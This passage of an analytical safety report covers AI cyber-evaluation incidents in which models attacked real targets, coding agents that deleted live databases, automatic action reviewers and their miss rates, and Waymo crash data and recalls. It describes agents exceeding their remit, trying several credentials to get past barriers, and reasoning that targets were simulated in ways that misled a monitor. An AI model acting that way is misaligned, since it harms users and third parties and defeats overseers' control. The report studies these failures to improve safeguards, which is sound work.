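| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better, while OpenAI's models got worse with each release. GPT-5.5's low score came mostly from practical obstacles it met or expected, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might go ahead with an attack. Opus 5 usually wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is a better reason to hold back. Yet both models frequently continued the attack in replays of the real incident, where it was already under way, so a model that rarely starts an attack may still fail to stop one in progress.

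Evaluation awareness could account for some of the improvement in the Claude models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra in simulation before its release, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Testing in simulation meant that nobody outside could get hurt, but it also made the result less certain.

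Even so, evaluators should not dismiss bad behaviour because a model wrote that nothing was real. Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

### The institute's changes, and how to test them

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. By October 1, it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

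- **Network access:** Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- **Live monitoring:** A monitor watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Task design:** Staff check that each task is correctly specified and has a solution by the intended route, and they set limits on the assumption that a model may exceed its remit.

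The institute also searched old records for incidents it had missed. By August it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Developers may provide a further check. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI said it would review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. An evaluator would then need a second organisation to agree with its judgment about risk.

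The old overall incident rate was 8%, high enough that a fairly short clean record would show some improvement. About 36 independent runs without an unsanctioned action would put the 95% upper confidence bound at 8%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such runs. Either record would be weak evidence unless the runs used models at least as capable and persistent as Mythos 5, on tasks hard enough to prompt unsanctioned actions.

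An absence of further incidents would not show which change had worked. To test the network controls, the institute could count attempts to reach forbidden addresses and publish how many succeeded. It could also place a harmless target outside the permitted area and have a closely supervised agent try to reach it. Many attempts with no successes would be good evidence that the controls work. If there were no attempts, the improvement would have to come from the model or the task.

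The institute can already test its monitor on the roughly 300 simulated runs in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code. If the monitor flagged all of them in time, its miss rate on similar attacks would probably be below 1%, or below about 3% if runs of the same scenario are so alike that they count as only 100 independent runs. The 112 unaffected runs from July could provide a first estimate of the false alarm rate. The institute should repeat the test with the agent's reasoning hidden, because false claims that a target was simulated misled Anthropic's offline monitor. The time from the first harmful action to the alert matters as much as the miss rate, because a monitor that caught every attack three days late would be of limited use.

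Comparing solvable tasks with otherwise similar impossible ones would help show how much task design matters. If agents go out of bounds much more often on the impossible tasks, checking that each task has a solution should prevent many of these violations. If the rates are close, the institute will have to rely on the other two changes.

The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI stopped its runs within an hour, but on a Tuesday morning with the relevant staff available. An unannounced weekend drill would show whether it could stop them as quickly outside working hours.

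## Coding agents with access to live systems

Coding agents run commands on their users' machines, often with credentials for live systems. They are already on sale, so they are experimental only in a loose sense, but developers can't know how each new model will behave on every customer's systems. Exposure is also far greater than in a laboratory. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. When something goes wrong, the harm falls mostly on users and their customers.

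### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for managing car rental businesses' reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate version of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

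To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. Railway's programming interface (API) carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. An explanation that a model writes after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action. The rule was also too narrow to cover the deletion. It prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands", which are commands for a version-control program, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

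On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the backups seemed to be gone too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, by April 27. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps offsite copies for disasters. The data was recoverable because the agent's request had not erased every copy.

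Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for the API. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would make each token's powers clearer. Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the website did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more power than its job required.

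The delay makes a mistaken deletion less harmful if somebody notices in time, but no less likely. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, whereas the owner of a rarely used archive might not notice a deletion for weeks.

### Asking the user to approve each action

An approval prompt shows the user a command the agent proposes, and the command runs only if the user accepts it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*), and in August that they approved 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

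A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because if only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99.99% of commands. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of approval fatigue. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

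Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If human and automatic failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people too.

An agent can also cause harm while someone is watching it closely. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes an accident in February 2026 with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a stored record of what exists. He had asked Claude Code to remove some duplicate resources. The agent loaded an old record that listed his live course platform, then said it would delete everything on the record because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev read the message,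 thought it sounded logical and let the agent continue. It destroyed the platform, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Amazon restored the data 24 hours later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

People may review more carefully when a request seems worth their attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, but only 3% of individual commands. Many users have stopped answering prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

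### Restricting what the agent can reach

A sandbox lets a coding agent change only the folders and contact only the network addresses that the user has approved in advance, so its protection does not depend on anyone judging a command correctly. Claude Code includes one. Anthropic considers it safe but laborious, since users must configure each new capability, and some tasks need access that breaks the isolation.

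Credentials need similar limits. PocketOS had separated its staging and live systems, but the token let the agent reach the live system from staging. If the token had worked only for web domains, Railway would have refused the deletion regardless of how the agent interpreted its rules.

Researchers tested this kind of barrier in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026). With neutral instructions and no barrier, coding agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs, or 7% (95% interval about 3% to 16%). When the researchers added a server-side gate to refuse destructive requests, it refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and none got through. One agent made seven attempts and reported trying several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The PocketOS agent did much the same, but here the stronger token did not help.

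Separating systems can also be cheap. Against Claude's advice, Grigorev had put a new website on the same infrastructure as his course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Under the ALARP test, that cost would hardly be grossly disproportionate to the risk of losing the platform. He now runs every Terraform command himself, keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores one automatically every night to check that it works. Replit, another maker of coding agents, began automatically separating development and live databases after its agent deleted a customer's data in July 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

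### Having a second model review actions

Sometimes the job is to change a live system, and a strict barrier would block the work itself. A reviewer can allow one deletion and refuse another. Auto mode does this in five steps:

1. The agent can read and search files without review, and can run any commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode ignores advance approvals that are broad enough to permit almost anything.
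2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can check them through version control.
3. A second model, the classifier, examines everything else. It gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

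The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, which is roughly how Mythos 5's reasoning misled the company's offline monitor. But the classifier may then be unable to determine whether a job the agent is trying to cancel belongs to the user or to a colleague.

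In March, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few overeager actions, the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

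In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a reviewer flags 80% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer catches 80 harmful actions, misses 20 and raises about 5,000 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 64 is real.

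A person who handled every alarm would still have much less work than with approval prompts. At ten seconds per decision, the alarms would take 14 hours, compared with almost 2,800 hours for all million actions. But the person would soon learn that nearly every alarm is false. If they became as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they would let through 69 of the 80 that the reviewer had caught. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 12,500.

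Auto mode avoids much of this problem by sending the alarm back to the agent. A false alarm then usually costs one more attempt instead of a person's attention. The user's attention is still limited, though, and this affects how cautious the classifier can be. With 100 harmful actions in a million, Anthropic's published rates imply the following:

| Version of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | False alarms |
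|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | About 7 | About 85,000 |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | About 17 | About 4,000 |

The reasoning step removes about 81,000 false alarms but lets through ten additional harmful actions. This is probably sensible for routine programming, since users who are constantly interrupted may switch the reviewer off. It is harder to justify when one of those ten actions could delete a company's only copy of its data.

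Retries could also weaken the protection. If an agent attempted a harmful action three times and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43%. That chance would be lower if the classifier tended to make the same decision each time. Anthropic also instructs the agent not to work around a block.

### Outside tests of automatic reviewers

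Auto mode has done much worse in some independent tests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an early test in which auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions (81%) that went beyond the user's authorisation. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, but auto mode also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions in the category that the classifier reviews.

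In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer versions of three products on the same set of tasks. The tasks are deliberately ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of projects without saying whose files it may delete, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own. As the agents worked, Claude Code's reviewer missed 54% of out-of-scope actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

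These figures partly reflect gaps in the instructions. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that put the action out of scope. The researchers therefore added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | False alarm rate, original request | False alarm rate, limits stated |
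|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's miss rate on the original requests differs from the earlier 54% because its reviewer's decisions on the same action sometimes varied between rounds. Over three rounds, the reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

Stating a clear limit reduced both misses and false alarms, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually raises more false alarms. Using a stronger model did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. Even with the limits stated, Codex approved 16 actions in one round that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it assessed their effects as small or reversible.

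The limits also changed what the agents tried to do. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks with each product, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such proposals is about 2.3% of tasks for each product. However, these limits were complete and correct because Yang and colleagues took them from the answer key. A real user has to think of limits before knowing what the agent will try, and Crane had no reason to write a rule about a token he thought could only manage domains.

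Tests with deliberate attacks give lower miss rates. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created test cases for Anthropic by inserting attacks into records of coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate on these cases, which included attacks Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. But the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use. Auto mode's results varied widely on records of Anthropic's own 2026 incidents.

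### Whether safer tools lead people to take more risk

If people respond to a better reviewer by giving agents more freedom, the added risk could cancel the benefit. Users do give agents more freedom as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to supervise the agent as it works instead of approving its actions in advance. That can catch an agent that is slowly going wrong, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

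This trend is not good evidence that safer tools cause people to take more risks. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February 2026, a month before *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the first public version of auto mode, so users were granting more autonomy without it. Anthropic notes that some of them may simply have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

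Anthropic's testers let through 86% of dangerous commands, and auto mode let through 11%. By a rough calculation, someone who reviewed as poorly as the testers would have to face almost eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode left them worse off. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. But this figure doesn't measure whether people also give agents more dangerous work, such as maintaining a live database. And a careful user who used to catch 95% of dangerous commands would let through more than twice as many after switching to auto mode, even with no extra use.

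Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is encouraging, but the overall rate of serious harm in each mode also depends on how often its sessions were flagged. If the systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at 7.2 per 100,000 sessions compared with 6.3. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and counted the harmful actions in each group over several months would compare the modes much more reliably.

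By November 12, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan, with a few exceptions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The default therefore now applies to users who review permission prompts carefully as well as those who had stopped reading them. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice would probably not have helped Crane, whose agent was doing a routine task in staging.

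## Driverless cars on public roads

The data on driverless cars are much better than the data on AI agents. Operators count the miles their cars drive, American rules require them to report many crashes, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. So outsiders can estimate a crash rate for driverless cars and compare it with the rate for human drivers. But companies were testing on public roads long before they had enough miles for this comparison, and in two early cases much of what went wrong was due to poor oversight.

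### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system had been controlling the car, a Volvo, for 19 minutes with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

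Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 350 feet away. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if that would only make a crash less severe, so it relied on the safety driver to respond. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down about six seconds before impact. She looked up with about a second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

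The car approached at 45 mph. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 200 feet to stop. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had weakened several other protections. It had deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera recorded the drivers, but Uber rarely checked whether they followed its procedures. One person's attention was therefore the last safeguard against a system that Uber expected to fail sometimes. The NTSB calls the driver's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency". This resembles the approval fatigue of people who supervise coding agents.

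There was little warning in the road's history. Its ten-year crash record listed no injured pedestrians on that stretch. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians there in one day, although a nearby concert probably raised the number.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's insufficient oversight, as the state had no safety-focused process for approving tests. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. Uber could have used two of these measures before the crash but had chosen not to. That choice would be hard to justify under the ALARP test.

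### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally a safety measure, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard, but here it may have caused further injury.

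The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and General Motors, investigated what Cruise told regulators. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors. Its report, which Cruise (2024) made public, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video of the crash without commentary. Poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators and could not determine which video the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had seen.

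The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California states in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had to describe in writing what happened after the crash and left out the dragging. Cruise gave the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, the same day, but did not correct the omission in its ten-day report. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching the video.

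On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Among its reasons, the agency said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, as Newsday reports, recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. It later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, $112,500 to California's utilities commission. These penalties total about $2.1 million, and losing the permits probably cost the company far more.

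The suspension came 22 days after the crash. If the DMV had received a full account on October 3, it could have considered a suspension about three weeks earlier. Crash reporting reduces risk only if the report is accurate, and the company under investigation usually holds the best evidence, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after their own incidents.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. It publishes crash data for five of them: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in those five areas with no human driver. The approximate counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions in crashes and the numbers of crashes avoided that Waymo reports. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crash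 counts but treat the human crash rate as exact.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
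| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Even at the least favourable end of each interval, Waymo's crash rate is much lower than the human rate. The count of serious crashes is the most fragile, because Waymo includes a crash only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it "unknown" if it has not obtained the report by publication. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

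Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement. Waymo's cars had 88 that caused injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected. These make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, a human driver presumably ran into the back of a Waymo, but the company counts crashes regardless of fault and does not report in its summary how many happened this way.

Peer-reviewed papers on smaller samples found similar results. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports its headline results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, reported 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported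 crashes of all kinds. Each larger sample includes the miles in the smaller ones, so these results are not separate confirmations.

New miles are a better check. Waymo had reported about 220.6 million miles by the end of March 2026, and those figures also imply three serious crashes. Over the next three months it added about 51 million miles, apparently without another serious crash. At the human rate, about eight would be expected over that distance. Late police reports could still change this result.

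Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re led with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars with better safety features explain very little of the difference.

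### How fair the human benchmark is

Waymo's researchers construct the human rate in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the areas where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. A collision between two human drivers counts twice, because both drivers' miles are in the total.
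3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. For crashes with any injury, they add an estimate of those that nobody reported to the police.

The second step prevents the mistake of comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A Waymo that hits another car counts as one crashed Waymo, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as a fair comparison would.

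The fourth step, correcting for unreported crashes, is more open to dispute. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, and correcting for this raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit these cities, and Waymo gives no uncertainty interval for it. But the benchmark would have to overstate the human rate more than fivefold to erase the difference. The figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no correction, so they probably understate the human rates.

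Location matters more, because the benchmark rate for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. The weighting cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in it.

The benchmark also includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody knows how many miles people drive unimpaired. The data therefore show that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on these streets, but not that they drive better than a careful, sober person.

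Some of the benefit may arise because a Waymo has no driver to injure and often no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that deploy an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That seems a good answer, and the benchmark also counts injuries to people outside the car.

Much of this research comes from Waymo. The journals had outside reviewers check the methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Hawkins, a transport journalist at The Verge, reports that some safety advocates still consider the data incomplete. The mileage is hardest to check because federal crash reports do not include it and Waymo publishes it voluntarily.

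*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the types of crash that human and automated drivers have, using reports from every company that files them. It finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reduction in crashes at intersections. But the mix of crash types doesn't show whether automated drivers have fewer crashes in total.

An incident rate can also be misleading when the incidents and the miles come from different places. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, not far below a national rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The paper warns that its incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while its miles come only from California. Waymo's comparison is much more careful.

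Driverless cars could have a lower crash rate per mile and still cause more crashes overall if they add enough traffic. By Waymo's own figures, a Waymo mile carries about 18% of the injury-crash risk of a human-driven mile, so injury crashes would increase only if Waymo drove more than 5.5 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced. Waymo gives a different threshold, a rise of more than 80% in total mileage. Waymo is unlikely to drive 5.5 times as far on trips people would otherwise make by car, but a trip they would otherwise make by train, or not at all, may replace no human-driven miles, in which case it adds a small risk.

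### How many miles would settle the question of deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), uses a US rate of roughly 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

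Waymo's total for the five areas was just short of this at the end of June 2026 and almost certainly passed it in early July. At about 4 million miles a week, it would reach around 360 million by early December. Whether that total is evidence of a low death rate depends on the number of deaths, since each death raises the mileage required.

| Deaths in the record | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million | When Waymo would reach this at its recent pace |
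|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | July 2026 |
| 1 | 435 million | Spring 2027 |
| 2 | 578 million | Around the end of 2027 |
| 3 | 711 million | Summer 2028 |

The comparison with human drivers also depends on which deaths are counted. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo counts crashes that involve contact with its car, regardless of fault, so its method would include a crash like this one, although Dallas is not yet among the five areas. Leaving such deaths out would make the comparison unfair to human drivers, because their rate includes many crashes that somebody else started.

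The national figure is a poor match for Waymo's roads because it includes freeways and rural roads. It also divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle, so a death in a two-car crash counts only once across both cars' mileage. Comparing it with every death in a crash involving a Waymo therefore makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should, as with crashes. Waymo has published a local benchmark for fatal crashes but says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference.

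How soon there are enough miles depends on how safe the cars are. If their true death rate were 80% below the national figure, similar to the reduction in injury crashes, they would have about a 75% chance of no more than one death in 435 million miles, which would pass the test. If they were only 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing it, or roughly 24 years at Waymo's current pace. The calculation also pools every version of the software, so a dangerous new release might not affect the average for a long time. Waymo says that dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each.

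Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the cars would prevent many familiar kinds of fatal crash, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot include mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

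### Recalls and investigations, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a bus with its stop arm out and lights flashing. Waymo finished installing corrected software on November 17 and filed a recall in December. The company reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

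On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the correction had worked. The inquiry does not mean NHTSA has found that the recall failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but the total is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

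Waymo's published totals suggest that its cars drove roughly 150 million miles before the correction and 190 million in the year after it. If the correction had no effect, about 56% of incidents would have come afterwards. A majority of incidents after the correction would therefore mean that it reduced the rate per mile by at most about a fifth. However, officials, parents and bus operators probably looked harder for violations once the problem was public, so the real improvement may be larger. The correction clearly did not eliminate the behaviour, but NHTSA could largely settle how much it helped by publishing monthly counts, ideally from buses that carried cameras throughout.

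Road works are a second recurring problem. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. From November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because of the repeated incursions (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The incursions had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

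Waymo points out that the freeway construction incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It stopped using freeways in its other markets too. The halt was its second to freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then issued two more recalls, one because its cars entered closed freeway lanes and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls cover all 4,488 of its cars. When Waymo filed them, it was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

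These failures hardly affect the crash rates, because the benchmark excludes freeways and a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash. These near misses matter because the next car to make the same mistake could kill a road worker or a child getting off a bus. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so a mistake that occurs once in 10 million miles happens about every two and a half weeks. A motorist who drives 13,000 miles a year would take almost 800 years to cover that distance. The cars also share software, so a flaw in one is usually a flaw in all of them (a common-cause failure). Shared software also lets Waymo correct every car at once, if the correction works.

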